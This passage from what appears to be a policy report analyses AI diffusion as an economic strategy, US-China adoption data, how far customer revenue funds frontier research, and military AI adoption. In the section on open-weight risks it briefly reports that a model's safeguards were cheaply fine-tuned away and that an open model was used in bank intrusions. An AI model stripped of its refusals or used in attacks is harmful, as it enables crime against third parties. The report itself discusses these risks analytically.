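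3. **Does it raise the chance of war?** This needs its own question because a perfectly aligned system could still help to start one. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum worry that small autonomous drones could do great damage without clearly crossing a nuclear red line, until the victim threatens force to stop them. Rendall and colleagues add that AI capability is much harder to count than aircraft or missiles, so two governments might each enter a crisis believing they would win.

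4. **Can the country reverse it?** A government can end a subsidy or lift a pause, and a six-month pause that turns out to be unnecessary costs about six months. It can't recall model weights that people have already downloaded, or easily withdraw a system once hospitals have dismissed the staff who did the work before.

The answers have to be weighed together rather than added up into a score. A reversible policy that slightly speeds up frontier AI development may be worth trying and monitoring. An irreversible one needs much better evidence on the other three questions, especially while nobody knows how fast safety research has to move to keep up.

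## Competing by spreading AI through the economy

A country can compete on how well it uses AI rather than on who builds the most capable model. The political scientist Jeffrey Ding argues that diffusion, the spread of a technology from its inventors into everyday use, explains which country became the leading economic power after each industrial revolution. If he is right about AI too, a few months' lead in model capability matters much less than how many firms can use the models.

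### Ding's theory

Ding's theory is about general-purpose technologies, such as the steam engine, electricity and the computer. In an interview published as Economic Innovation Group's *AI and the Global Battle for Tech Supremacy* (2024), he describes them as technologies that keep improving, have uses in many industries and require those industries to change how they work. Electric cars don't qualify because they are useful only for transport, but AI probably does. Ding points out that the patents citing machine-learning patents come from a much wider range of fields than those citing biotechnology patents.

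These technologies pay off slowly. When factories first adopted electricity, owners replaced the steam engine with an electric motor but kept the shafts and belts that carried power to the machines. Productivity rose little until they gave each machine its own motor and rearranged the factory. In an interview reproduced in *GPTs and the Rise and Fall of Great Powers* (Schneider and Hauser, 2023), Ding says such technologies have often taken four or five decades to spread.

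The delay gives other countries time to copy the inventor. *National security and economic competitiveness implications of AI*, Ding's 2023 testimony to a Senate committee, cites an estimate that rich countries owe 93 per cent of their productivity growth to knowledge from abroad. No country can monopolise a technology this broad, so the one that spreads it furthest through its economy gains most. Ding thinks this spread depends mainly on skills, and above all on how many ordinary engineers can adapt an existing invention to a particular business. Decades of faster productivity growth then make a country richer than its rivals, and it can turn that wealth into military strength.

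His account of the years from about 1870 to 1914 shows how this works. Germany led the world in chemistry, and the best American chemistry students went there for their doctorates. The United States was better at interchangeable manufacture, making parts so alike that any of them fits any copy of the product. The method spread through the making of sewing machines, bicycles and many other devices. Public investment in land-grant universities built up mechanical engineering all over the country, not just at elite institutions, and its engineers kept close ties with entrepreneurs. The United States overtook Britain in productivity and became the leading economy despite Germany's lead in chemistry.

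The United States also had a huge home market and plenty of raw materials, so its engineers were only part of the reason for its success. Japan is a second test of the theory. By the 1980s it dominated consumer electronics and had come within 5 or 10 per cent of American productivity, depending on the measure. Many Americans expected it to overtake the United States, but it stalled in the 1990s. Ding accepts that fiscal and monetary policy played a part, but he also blames a shortage of software engineers, which slowed the spread of computers through the rest of the economy.

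Ding thinks China has a "diffusion deficit". He sorted the indicators in the 2020 Global Innovation Index into those that measure invention and those that measure the spread of technology, such as links between businesses and universities. China's average world rank was 13.8 for invention and 47.2 for spread. The American averages were 11.9 and 26.9, so the United States also ranked better for invention than for spread, but by a much smaller margin. In 2018 more than 85 per cent of American firms used cloud computing, over twice the Chinese rate.

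Parts of this evidence are out of date. Ding listed industrial robots as a technology Chinese businesses had been slow to adopt, but China now has far more of them than the United States. In 2023 he also thought Chinese language models were years behind, which soon stopped being true. That mistake was about invention, so it doesn't refute his theory, but it is a reason to check his measure of diffusion against newer figures. Ding also told the senators that his argument is about economic growth and applies less to military power or control of supply chains.

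### What a diffusion strategy would fund

RAND's *Running the Right Artificial Intelligence Race* (2025) argues for a national diffusion strategy. The paper describes security officials in Washington as preparing for a sprint that the first country to reach AGI will win within a few years. It predicts a marathon instead, in which the United States and China compete over diffusion. That makes sense if AI resembles electricity, because no single invention would end the contest and most of the work would come after the invention. War on the Rocks describes "marathoners," who share this view, as the dominant camp among experts in both countries.

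Ding would fund community colleges, as well as applied technology centres and field services that help small businesses adopt AI. He also mentions vouchers to help small firms learn from leading ones, and cheaper access to compute for ordinary universities and businesses. The *AI Ready America Workshop Report* from NSF, the American government's science funding agency, adds data infrastructure for particular industries, a national programme to train teachers, and reviews of the rules that hold AI back in some sectors.

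Some of this already exists on a small scale. *Community Colleges Are Training the Applied AI Workforce*, in Issues in Science and Technology, describes a college with more than 125,000 students that built one of the first undergraduate degrees in applied AI and now helps other colleges copy it. The United States has more than 1,000 public community colleges.

Ding's theory suggests an order for the spending. Training people should start first, because it takes longest and everything else depends on it. Reviews of regulation should start at the same time, since they cost little. Industry data and field services should follow, and vouchers and other subsidies for buying AI should come last. A firm that gets a subsidy before it has anyone who can use the software will probably buy licences and keep working as before.

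Putting colleges ahead of subsidies may frustrate politicians, because subsidies produce measurable results within a year and colleges take longer. *It's Time for AI Policy to Get Serious*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, argues that the US needs bolder policies to raise demand for AI while it continues to expand supply. Subsidies raise demand quickly, but trained staff also raise it because they know what to ask for.

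### Who is ahead in adoption

*Hedged Bets on the U.S.-China AI Race*, a CSIS paper by Gray and Gary, compares three surveys. China leads in one, the two countries tie in another, and the United States leads in the third.

| Survey | What it counted | China | United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAS and Coleman Parkes, July 2024 | Organisations using generative AI | 83% | 65% |
| McKinsey, March 2025 | Use of AI, by region | 56% (Greater China) | 57% (North America) |
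| Microsoft, November 2025 | Working-age people using AI | 15.4% | 26.3% |

Workers surveyed by McKinsey in Greater China and North America were probably about equally likely to use AI in their jobs. In Greater China, 25 per cent used it only for work and another 31 per cent used it both for work and privately, compared with 15 and 42 per cent in North America. These figures add up to the totals in the table, 56 per cent for Greater China and 57 per cent for North America.

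The newer American figures also appear to conflict. Microsoft's *The state of global AI diffusion in 2026* (2026) reports that 31.3 per cent of working-age people in the United States used AI in the first quarter, which ranks the country 21st in the world. MediaPost's *Microsoft Tracks AI Adoption, U.S. Stalls* (2026) reported on the next edition in September. But Edelman's *Near-daily AI use among US adults has more than doubled* found that the share of adults using AI at least six days a week rose from 8 per cent in March 2026 to 19 per cent in August. These findings are compatible if few people are starting to use AI but existing users are using it more often.

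Much of the disagreement comes from what the surveys count. Counting an organisation as an adopter when one department uses AI gives a far higher rate than counting the share of staff who use it. *AI adoption in 2026* (Benaich, 2026) compares two current measures for businesses. Nearly nine in ten respondents to McKinsey's 2026 worldwide survey said their organisation regularly used AI in at least one function, but more than a third of them worked for organisations with over $1 billion in revenue. The payments company Ramp found that 55.9 per cent of the American businesses in its sample paid for AI in September.

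The wording of a survey question can double the measured rate of AI use. USAFacts' *How many Americans are using AI — and how?* (2026) reports a rate of 57 per cent in June 2025, more than twice Microsoft's figure from later that year. The higher rate comes from a Census Bureau question about whether anyone in the household had used AI at least once in the past two months.

Microsoft's estimate for China is less reliable than its estimate for the United States. It relies partly on anonymised data from more than a billion Windows devices, adjusted to account for other devices, according to Campus Technology's *AI Adoption Is Surging, but Infrastructure and Language Gaps Persist* (2026). Coverage is thin in parts of China, according to Our World in Data's *Estimated share of working-age adults who use generative AI* (2026). Even if Microsoft's percentages are right, CSIS calculates that China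 still has about 150 million working-age users, compared with about 58 million in the United States.

None of these surveys counts robots. China had 2,027,200 factory robots in operation in 2024, more than five times the American total of 393,700. *US Think Tank Surveyed 1,181 Chinese and US Firms* (Zhou, 2026) reproduces a RAND dataset of 1,181 AI developers, in which Chinese developers are also more involved in robotics, manufacturing, transport and energy, while American developers concentrate on software, health care, research and cybersecurity. The dataset is evidence of what these companies make, but their customers may be slow to use it.

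Chinese people are also much keener on AI than Americans. The news site ifeng (2026) reports from Stanford's AI Index that 84 per cent of Chinese respondents were excited about AI products, compared with 38 per cent of Americans. This enthusiasm may make it easier to carry out a policy of spreading AI through the economy, though people who are excited about AI don't necessarily use it.

On this evidence, neither country leads overall. The United States is probably ahead in the share of people who use AI and certainly in cloud computing, while China is well ahead in factory automation. Ding's claim that China has a general deficit now looks too strong.

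### Chinese models in American companies

Some American firms are adopting AI by using Chinese models. In November 2026 the chairmen of two House committees published the results of a seven-month investigation into this, citing Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor, as examples. Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026) reports that Airbnb runs customised versions of Alibaba's Qwen on American servers, where an assistant handles about 80,000 customer interactions a day. It also reports that DoorDash had made more than trivial use of 25 Chinese model families, and that Anysphere built its main model on one from Moonshot, a fact that became public only after an independent developer identified the Moonshot model.

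Chinese models accounted for 41 per cent of a year's downloads from the leading library of open models. In the latest independent ranking the committees consulted, the best American open-weight model came tenth, behind six Chinese ones. Luong (2026) explains in *Two Loops*, a paper for the US-China commission, that wide use leads developers to improve and adapt the models, which attracts more users. Developers have made over 113,000 variants of Qwen, more than they have made of Meta's and Google's models combined, according to American Action Forum's *Rethinking the Open Source AI Debate*.

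The chairmen compare this with Huawei's network equipment, which American carriers bought because it was cheap and worked. Congress later had to fund a $5 billion programme to replace it. The House Homeland Security Committee also points to new licences that require some large users to negotiate separate terms, and to reports that Beijing has considered limiting foreign access to China's best models.

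The comparison with Huawei is only partly convincing. Airbnb and DoorDash had not paid any Chinese developer, and Beijing can't withdraw a model that already runs on an American server. Switching models would be inconvenient but feasible. DoorDash told the committees that replacing a model embedded in a larger system could take up to six months, but that it could move most other uses almost immediately. The hidden origin of Anysphere's model is more worrying, because customers can't check a model for security flaws if they don't know they are using it. Independent researchers found that some Chinese models wrote less secure code when a prompt mentioned politically sensitive topics.

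Under Ding's theory, Airbnb is a small American success because it put a foreign invention to work, as American manufacturers once did with European ones. An economy-wide ban on Chinese models would therefore slow the spread of AI in the United States unless firms had a good substitute. The chairmen's narrower recommendations would bar the models from federal systems, federal contract work and high-risk functions in critical infrastructure, and would fund an American open-weight alternative.

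In August, Microsoft (2026) published an open letter with a similar aim, arguing that people will judge American leadership by whether an open ecosystem reaches every sector, not by one frontier model. Microsoft sells cloud computing and can profit whichever model its customers run, but its argument fits the evidence on why companies choose Chinese models. According to Quartz (2026), DoorDash's AI laboratory found that a Moonshot model and Anthropic's Fable 5 both outperformed the older Anthropic models it had used and cost less. Companies like DoorDash will use American models if they are cheap enough.

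### Whether AI could do the work of adopting itself

Ding's theory assumes that people have to do most of the work of adoption. If AI agents could study a business, connect its data, write the software and train the staff, a shortage of engineers would no longer slow adoption. The country with the best agents might then spread AI fastest, in which case racing at the frontier would also be the best way to spread AI through the economy.

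In his 2024 interview, Ding called a version of this objection reasonable but replied that putting AI to commercial use would still be messy, because people would have to deploy and monitor the systems and organisations would have to adapt. AI agents have improved a great deal since then, which has weakened his point about deployment more than his point about organisations.

The United States leads at the frontier, but so far it hasn't been the fastest adopter. The United Arab Emirates, which is far behind at the frontier, tops Microsoft's list of AI adoption rates at 70.1 per cent, more than double the American rate. This is weak evidence about what agents could do inside firms, though, because people can sign up for a chatbot without reorganising anything.

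The history of steel is more useful, because adoption took decades even after the technical problem was largely solved. Schneider, Ding's interviewer, cites the historian Elting Morison's argument that everything was in place for the move from iron to steel by 1857. Ironworkers hesitated because the new process threatened the habits and ranks their security depended on. The NSF workshop found something similar with AI, with front-line staff adopting it before their institutions did. Schneider thinks today's venture capital and integrated national economy could make adoption faster than in the past, but he worries that voters or threatened industries might block changes that come too quickly.

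A country that starts with worse AI can still finish adopting it first if its firms reorganise faster. Suppose, as a made-up example, that an industry needs ten years to adopt AI, six for technical work and four for changing jobs, rules and responsibilities. AI that does the technical work ten times as fast cuts the total to 4.6 years. A rival country gets equally good AI seven months later, but its firms need only three years to reorganise, so it finishes first, after about 4.2 years.

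Suppose AI also speeds up reorganisation. If reorganisation goes 1.7 times as fast in both countries, they finish at about the same time. If it goes ten times as fast, the country with the better AI finishes after one year and its rival after about a year and a half. So AI only has to make reorganisation somewhat faster for the objection to hold. That could happen if new firms designed around AI replaced old ones, which is easier to imagine in software than in hospitals or power companies.

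Even then, the frontier leader would be less than seven months ahead in adoption, because its advantage can't exceed its lead in models if the rival's institutions are no slower and the rival has enough chips to run the agents. Having enough chips may be the more important condition. American firms control most of the world's AI compute, and a country that relied on agents to spread AI would need compute in every industry at once. Self-adopting AI is therefore a better argument for plentiful compute than for reaching AGI first. It would become an argument for racing if the lead in models grew quickly, as it might in an intelligence explosion.

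### The risks of a diffusion policy

Diffusion does well on the first of the four risk questions, its effect on frontier development. Community colleges and field services take few people or chips from safety research and hardly speed up frontier training, although revenue from more customers might speed it up. An American open-weight programme needs more care, since a model good enough to replace Qwen would have to be close to the frontier. Beijing has little reason to answer an American scheme for training workers with a crash programme for AGI, because it is already pursuing adoption.

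Wider use of AI means more operational accidents, including some in hospitals and power grids. Jackson (2026) argues in *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance* that countries compete over net benefits, the gains from AI minus the harm from accidents, misuse and disruption. A country that handles failures well can therefore gain more from the same technology. For a diffusion programme, this means starting where mistakes do little harm and paying for backup systems and incident reporting along with the software.

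Open weights also help attackers. According to the House report, it cost an estimated $4,400 to cut the rate at which Zhipu's newest model refused harmful requests from about 95 per cent to between 3 and 6 per cent. The chairmen also cite public reports that whoever broke into several South Korean banks this autumn used a Chinese open-source hacking tool with a DeepSeek model. An American open-weight model would carry the same risk, so the government should test it for cyber abilities before release.

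Civilian adoption of AI does little to make war more likely, except in infrastructure, where badly secured AI could give an enemy a target in a crisis.

Some of these measures are easier to reverse than others. Congress can end a voucher scheme in a year and a college can close a course, but nobody can recall model weights once they are published. One of the better ideas in the House report is for companies to keep a record of which models they use and where each came from, which would make the models easier to replace.

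### How a diffusion policy fails

The most likely failure is that firms buy AI but keep working as before, like the factory owners who replaced steam engines with electric motors but kept the belts. Licences and payments would rise without an increase in output per hour. Neither payment data such as Ramp's nor opinion surveys can show whether this is happening, although 42 per cent of respondents to the Census survey reported a boost in productivity.

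Both countries also confuse spending with progress, but in different ways. CSIS calculates that, excluding data centres and related equipment and software, American GDP grew by only 0.1 per cent in the first half of 2025, so most growth came from building AI capacity rather than using it. In China, local governments provide about 80 per cent of industrial support, and companies compete so hard for it that profits suffer. Total profits from electric vehicles fell by a third between 2017 and 2024. Many Chinese AI data centres reportedly stand unused. Officials with a target of 90 per cent adoption have a stronger incentive to count installations than to check how people use them.

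Average results can also look good when a few large companies gain and small ones, which lack engineers, get nothing. Ding saw this problem in China in 2023, when language models were still too expensive for small and medium-sized businesses to use. A government would notice the problem only if it published results by firm size.

Even a successful policy may show no productivity gain for years if AI follows the pattern of electricity, and this is the hardest problem for an evaluator. The government could let a bad programme run for a decade while waiting for national statistics, or might cancel a good one after two years without gains. It could instead compare firms that received help with similar firms that applied and didn't get it, perhaps choosing the recipients by lottery. After a year or two, the firms that got help should have changed who does what, and should be completing invoices,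 repairs or tests faster or with fewer errors. If they have only bought more software, the programme isn't working.

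## Checking whether adoption pays for the frontier race

Spreading AI through the economy is an alternative to racing only if the money customers spend doesn't speed up the race. American firms buy much of their AI from the companies that are trying to build AGI. In the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic, one of the largest of these companies, spent roughly 15 to 35 cents of each dollar of customer revenue on computing power for research and training, judging from its published finances. Customers probably contribute more to the race indirectly, by convincing investors and lenders that demand will keep growing.

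### One dollar in Anthropic's accounts

Anthropic filed for a stock market listing in October 2026 and added its third-quarter results on 2 November. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) reports revenue of $16.956 billion for July to September. *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026) puts operating expenses at $17.5 billion. Nearly $10 billion of that paid for compute and infrastructure, according to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*.

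For each dollar of revenue, Anthropic spent about 59 cents on compute. Another 12 cents was a non-cash charge for matching donations, and about 32 cents covered everything else, such as staff and the cut that cloud companies take when they resell its models. The total is $1.03, or 3 cents more than the customer paid.

The next step needs an estimate of how Anthropic divides its compute between research and serving customers. Most of its compute spending in 2025 went to research and training, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026). Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) reports that OpenAI split its compute about evenly that year. Anthropic's revenue has since grown about twelvefold in a year while its compute spending has grown about fourfold, so serving customers may now use a larger share of its compute.

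| Share of compute used for research and training | Research and training, per dollar | Serving customers, per dollar |
|---|---|---|
| 60 per cent (a guess at Anthropic in 2025) | 35 cents | 24 cents |
| 50 per cent (OpenAI in 2025) | 30 cents | 30 cents |
| 25 per cent (a guess, if serving has grown a lot) | 15 cents | 44 cents |

Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research compute in 2024, with only about $500 million of it going to the final training runs that produce released models. At that ratio, final runs would take between 1.5 and 3.5 cents of each dollar customers pay Anthropic. But the other research spending, on experiments and synthetic data, also advances the frontier, so the full 15 to 35 cents spent on research better measures what customers contribute to a race.

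A year earlier, customers couldn't have paid for this research. Anthropic spent $2.51 on compute for each dollar of revenue in the first quarter of 2025 and 48 cents in the second quarter of 2026, according to Parekh (2026), in *AI*. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI took in $6 billion between August and December 2025 and spent about $4 billion on compute to serve users. If OpenAI's research used as much compute as serving users did, the remaining $2 billion covered at most half of the research bill, and investors had to pay the rest.

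### What an extra dollar would do

These averages don't show the effect of one more customer brought in by a government programme. Staff costs hardly change, so after spending 24 to 44 cents of each dollar to serve that customer, Anthropic has 56 to 76 cents left. It could spend anywhere from none to all of that on research. If the customer buys through Amazon, Google or Microsoft, Epoch AI calculates that the cloud company also keeps about 20 to 40 cents.

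At the end of September, Anthropic had $146.6 billion in cash, short-term investments and available credit, enough to pay its compute bill for more than three years at the third-quarter rate. An extra dollar of sales may therefore not change this year's training. But if the bill kept quadrupling every year, that money would last only a little over a year without revenue. Sales matter mainly for how much compute Anthropic can afford in 2028, much of which it has to order well in advance.

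### The indirect links

When a company gains customers, investors have a reason to expect it to gain more. In October some investors were discussing a value of $1.5 trillion to $1.7 trillion for Anthropic, Parekh reports. That is $22 to $25 for each dollar of annual revenue at the third-quarter rate. One more dollar of sales wouldn't raise the company's value by that much, but faster growth could raise it by far more. Anthropic's finance chief, Krishna Rao, said that small changes in monthly or weekly growth lead to very different outcomes, with a very wide range one to two years out (quoted in 24/7 Wall St., 2026). If Anthropic kept growing by 47 per cent a quarter, as it did in the third, after two years it would be about one and a half times as large as if it had grown by 40 per cent a quarter.

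Larger chip orders are a second indirect link between adoption and frontier research. Anthropic says its dedicated infrastructure will let it replace expensive short-term compute with cheaper long-term capacity, so a company that orders more chips to serve customers may also pay less for research. It can also move many of those chips to training when demand drops. But Epoch AI notes that a developer may not control the chips a cloud partner uses to run its models, so it can't always move them.

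Coding tools connect adoption to AGI more closely than most products do, because AI developers use the tools they sell in their own research. Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies* reports that OpenAI researchers' use of coding agents, valued at the prices customers pay, has recently doubled about every month. Anthropic warned in its amended filing that it might "imminently" meet its own definition of "dramatically accelerated progress attributable to AI". Parekh credits Anthropic's growth to its coding tool, Claude Code, and a related product for office work. The companies would want good coding agents for their own research even if nobody bought them, so customers are only partly responsible for the speedup. But a dollar spent on coding agents probably advances the frontier more than a dollar spent on, say, a translation service.

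There is less evidence on usage data. Customers' requests show developers where a model fails, and CSIS suggests that heavy private use of AI in China could generate data that later improves commercial products. But many business contracts forbid training on the customer's data, which limits how useful data from the customers added by an adoption policy would be.

Political support is also hard to measure. Anthropic has more than 11,900 customers that each bring it at least $100,000 a year in revenue, and they would complain if a new rule cut off a model they depend on. They would have less reason to complain if the next one were delayed. Wide use of AI hasn't guaranteed support for building more of it. When technology shares fell in November 2026, Reuters reported that investors worried, among other things, that the Democrats' midterm victory would slow data centre construction.

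### What weakens the connection

Serving customers uses chips that could train models. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) cites an informal estimate that demand for tokens is growing about tenfold a year and supply only three- to fourfold. Selling more subscriptions doesn't solve the shortage, since ten times as much use costs the provider roughly ten times as much, as an expert explains in Scientific American's *What is the AI compute crunch—and how will it affect chatbots?* Anthropic has responded by making a smaller model the default in its chatbot. It also spent $5 billion in the third quarter renting chips at short notice.

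Over a longer period, serving customers hasn't crowded out research. OpenAI spent $6.8 billion on compute in 2024, nearly three-quarters of it on research. In 2025 it spent $16.3 billion, about half of it on research. Its spending on research compute therefore rose from about $5 billion to about $8 billion. A burst of adoption might slow research for a few months while chips are scarce, then speed it up once new data centres open.

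Many customers don't need a frontier model. When Airbnb runs Alibaba's Qwen on American servers, the frontier developers get nothing. China is the clearest example of wide adoption that brings developers little money. Its six leading AI companies together earn about 10 per cent as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic do, according to Epoch AI. An American strategy based on cheap open models might similarly limit American developers' income.

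Competition from open models might not make frontier developers slow down. Epoch AI argues that frontier models have only a small lead over open ones, so a company can't expect to profit for long from any fixed level of capability and faces pressure to keep building better models. Open models therefore take revenue from frontier developers but also give them a stronger motive to stay ahead. Which effect is stronger depends on whether investors keep funding frontier development.

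Competition is already reducing what developers earn. Price cuts and discounts cost Anthropic about $600 million between the second and third quarters, roughly a tenth of what its growth would otherwise have added. Its operating margin, adjusted for stock pay and the donation charges, fell from 19 to 15 per cent, though Nolan attributes the fall largely to the expensive short-term compute.

### Whether training budgets follow revenue or hopes of AGI

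Customers' payments are small compared with what companies are investing. Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) reported in April that the largest cloud and internet companies would spend nearly $700 billion on AI capacity this year. Anthropic's revenue, at its third-quarter rate, is about $68 billion a year. The figures aren't directly comparable because the cloud companies build data centres for many customers besides the frontier laboratories. The five largest frontier developers probably had less than half of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI. But the comparison shows that much of the money comes from advertising, online shopping and ordinary cloud services, which an AI adoption policy would barely affect. Even those businesses may not bring in enough, since Epoch AI expected in June that capital spending at five of the companies would overtake their operating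 cash flow in the third quarter.

Anthropic's budget exceeds its current revenue. In the first half of 2026 it raised $110.8 billion from investors and lenders and took in $16.3 billion from customers. It has signed commitments of $895.4 billion, nearly all for compute and infrastructure. That equals about 13 years of revenue at the third-quarter rate.

Not everyone who funds the frontier race is betting on AGI. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) traces nearly $50 billion of debt for a building programme that Anthropic announced in November 2025, when its annualised revenue was below $9 billion. About $34.5 billion of the debt pays for Google's AI chips, which Anthropic will lease for five years. Broadcom, which supplies the chips, promised to cover most of the losses on $30 billion of that debt if Anthropic stopped paying. The lenders charged 5.75 per cent on most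 of the protected debt and 8.5 per cent on the $4.5 billion without protection. They get the same interest whether or not Anthropic builds AGI, so the rates reflect doubts about whether it will have enough revenue to pay for the leases.

Shareholders and managers can hope for much more. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the October filing as a business plan built on AI that improves AI, with a warning that the company will lose to its rivals if it doesn't develop such AI. On that reading, the company sets its research budget partly on hopes of something close to an intelligence explosion, and its sales help persuade lenders to finance that budget.

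Epoch AI concludes that financing is unlikely to be the immediate limit on frontier compute, but The Information, introducing a panel with executives from three smaller cloud companies, describes capital as the main bottleneck. Both could be right, because Anthropic has backing from Google and Broadcom, and a smaller company may not have similar support. Revenue from adoption matters more if money is the limit.

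The fall in AI shares in autumn 2026 is a partial test. On 5 November the Nasdaq Composite index lost 5.5 per cent in a day, as investors doubted both AI's financing and its returns. If budgets closely followed investors' hopes, some developers should have cut back. Anthropic went ahead with its plans. Its *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), dated 17 November, offered about 801 million new shares at $70 to $78 each. At those prices the sale would raise $56 billion to $63 billion before fees, more than three times Anthropic's third-quarter revenue.

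A few weeks are too short to prove much, since a company can't quickly leave contracts it has signed. Anthropic's customers, however, can leave whenever they like, as Kahn (2026) points out in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*. Slower sales growth doesn't seem to have held back Anthropic's orders either. Quarterly revenue growth fell from about 144 per cent to 47 per cent, yet its commitment to Google's cloud rose from $114.5 billion to $121.3 billion between the October filing and the November amendment. But growth of 47 per cent a quarter would still multiply revenue almost fivefold in a year. A better test would be a year in which sales kept rising while share prices stayed low, or the reverse.

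On present evidence, budgets depend more on expected revenue than on current revenue, and some of that expected revenue depends on AI becoming far more capable. Adoption can strengthen those expectations, but only a very large adoption programme would change them much. A government would need to spend about $680 million a year to account for 1 per cent of Anthropic's sales.

### Which adoption policies feed the frontier

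The table ranks the policies by how much each probably contributes to frontier development, from least to most. The ranking is a judgement based on where the money goes, and the first two policies are close.

| Policy | Who gets the money | Contribution to the frontier |
|---|---|---|
| Fixing public data | Public agencies and their contractors | Very small; any developer can use the data |
| Training workers | Colleges and teachers | Small and slow; raises demand for every kind of AI |
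| Buying smaller models | Cloud companies, or whoever made the model | Small if the model is open; moderate if a frontier developer sells it |
| Subsidising frontier subscriptions | Frontier developers | Direct and immediate |
| Exporting complete AI systems | Chipmakers, cloud companies and frontier developers | Potentially the largest, through long contracts and chip orders |

Buying a smaller model can still fund the frontier race. Anthropic, for example, sells small models too, and they use less compute per request, which leaves more chips for research. An official who wants to weaken the link between adoption and the frontier race has to consider who sells the model as well as its size.

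Subsidies for AI adoption increase spending on frontier research by much less than they cost. If a government spends $1 billion on subscriptions to Anthropic's models, and firms would have bought 60 per cent of them anyway, Anthropic gains $400 million in new revenue. At 15 to 35 cents in the dollar, $60 million to $140 million of that goes to research compute. That is a substantial sum for a safety laboratory but a small one for a company that spends nearly $10 billion a quarter on compute.

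Exports are harder to judge because they could slow frontier development slightly during a chip shortage but speed it up later. A chip answering questions for users in Jakarta isn't available to train a model in Texas. But a foreign government's ten-year contract for American chips, cloud services and models provides the predictable payments lenders like, which could help pay for more factories and data centres.

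A country can therefore train workers, repair its public data and use open models without contributing much to the race to AGI. Subsidies for frontier model subscriptions and exports of whole systems are partly frontier policy, so a government should assess their effect on misalignment risk before calling them adoption.

### Conditions on public purchasing

The simplest way for a public buyer to weaken the link between adoption and the frontier race is to test models on the actual job and buy the cheapest one that passes. If an older or open-weight model can sort benefit claims accurately, the agency doesn't need to pay for a frontier model. Contracts should also let agencies switch models at short notice. A developer can borrow less against a one-year contract than a ten-year one, though the agency may pay more for the shorter contract, as Anthropic does for short-term compute.

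Buying through a cloud company reduces the developer's share of the money and may keep the developer from using the chips for research. This works poorly with Google, which both sells cloud services and builds frontier models. Agencies can also forbid sellers to train on public-sector data, and would lose little by doing so.

The most useful condition might be to require every seller to report how it divides its compute between research, safety work and serving customers. Nobody would then have to guess at the 15 to 35 cents. Buyers could also insist on outside evaluators inside the company. Mowshowitz reads Anthropic as willing to accept such evaluators even if other developers don't, but as wanting other measures for pacing the frontier to cover the whole industry. A government can set the same terms for all its suppliers, but a developer may turn down a small contract. The terms would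 be more effective if they also covered defence contracts or if several governments adopted them together.

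## Competing by adopting existing AI in the armed forces

An army benefits from an AI model only when its soldiers use it. Much of the AI that would help them, such as software that finds vehicles in drone footage or predicts when an engine will fail, has existed for years. A country can therefore strengthen its military by getting this software into trained units, regardless of who reaches AGI first. Doing so also raises the risk of accidents and perhaps of war.

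Slow adoption by the armed forces can easily cancel out a lead in AI models. Suppose China matches each American model after seven months, its average lag. If the Pentagon takes 12 months to test and field a model and the Chinese military takes four, Chinese units get the new capability after 11 months and American units after 12. Cutting the American delay to six months would put American units five months ahead. Lengthening the lead in models from seven months to 13 would have the same effect but would probably cost far more. The four-month figure for China is hypothetical, but American certification can take more than a year, as Graylin points out.

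### Horowitz's theory of adoption capacity

In *The Diffusion of Military Power* (2010), the political scientist Michael Horowitz explains why countries that invent new ways of fighting often gain less from them than other countries do. In his adoption-capacity theory, the outcome depends on how much money and organisational change an innovation requires. The cost depends partly on whether a country can buy the parts commercially or has to develop them itself. The organisational change can involve a force's training, careers and understanding of its purpose. Forces that spend more on experiments and are less attached to a single main task find such changes easier.

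| Innovation | Money needed | Organisational change needed | Who benefits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft carriers | High | High | The few rich navies willing to reorganise |
| Nuclear weapons | High | Lower | States that can pay for them |
| Suicide bombing | Low | High | New groups with few habits to unlearn |

Britain built the first carrier with a full-length flight deck in 1918, but the American and Japanese navies made carriers the centre of their fleets. For years, many British admirals saw aircraft mainly as support for battleships.

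Horowitz applied the theory to AI in a 2018 article in the Texas National Security Review. Like Ding, he saw AI as a general-purpose technology, closer to electricity than to any one weapon. If commercial companies develop most of the technology, many countries can afford it and the first to use it gains little lasting advantage. Organisational change then matters more than money. But nobody can reliably measure a force's capacity for change before a war, so the theory is more useful for explaining past winners than for predicting future ones.

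### What existing AI does for armed forces

Intelligence analysis and targeting are the most developed uses. Project Maven, which the Pentagon started in 2017, searches images from drones and satellites for possible targets. CSET reported in 2024 that an American army corps using Maven in exercises needed about 20 people to match the targeting work of about 2,000 in the 2003 Iraq war. The main gain was in speed rather than accuracy. Bloomberg reported the same year that the corps's analysts correctly identified a tank 84 per cent of the time, compared with about 60 per cent for Maven, which fell below 30 per cent in snow.

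Drones can benefit from AI much simpler than a frontier model. In Ukraine, where jamming often cuts the link between pilot and drone, software can steer the drone over the last stretch to its target. CSIS estimated in 2025 that this raised the share of drones hitting their targets from 10–20 per cent to 70–80 per cent, so commanders can get the same number of hits with about a quarter as many drones.

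Useful software can spread slowly in military logistics. The American armed forces have had a policy of predicting equipment failures since the 2000s, but the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, found in 2022 that they had made limited progress and didn't consistently track the results.

Progress at the frontier matters more in cyber defence, because each new generation of models can find flaws that the last one missed. In the 2025 final of a Pentagon competition, AI systems found 54 flaws that the organisers had planted in software, and repaired 43 of them. Attackers can also use AI to find flaws, so a force that waits for a cheaper model may leave its networks exposed.

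### A drone programme on each side

In August 2023, the Pentagon announced Replicator, a program to field thousands of cheap autonomous systems within two years to offset China's larger numbers of ships and missiles. The Pentagon planned to spend about $1 billion on it. By the deadline, the armed forces had received hundreds of systems, not thousands. According to the Wall Street Journal, some were unreliable, and others cost too much or took too long to build in quantity. Officials also had trouble finding software that could control drones from different manufacturers together. In a test off California, one drone boat stalled and another ran into it.

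These problems all concerned manufacturing, buying and getting different suppliers' products to work together, not a lack of frontier AI capability. An analyst using Horowitz's theory would look for problems in roughly these areas.

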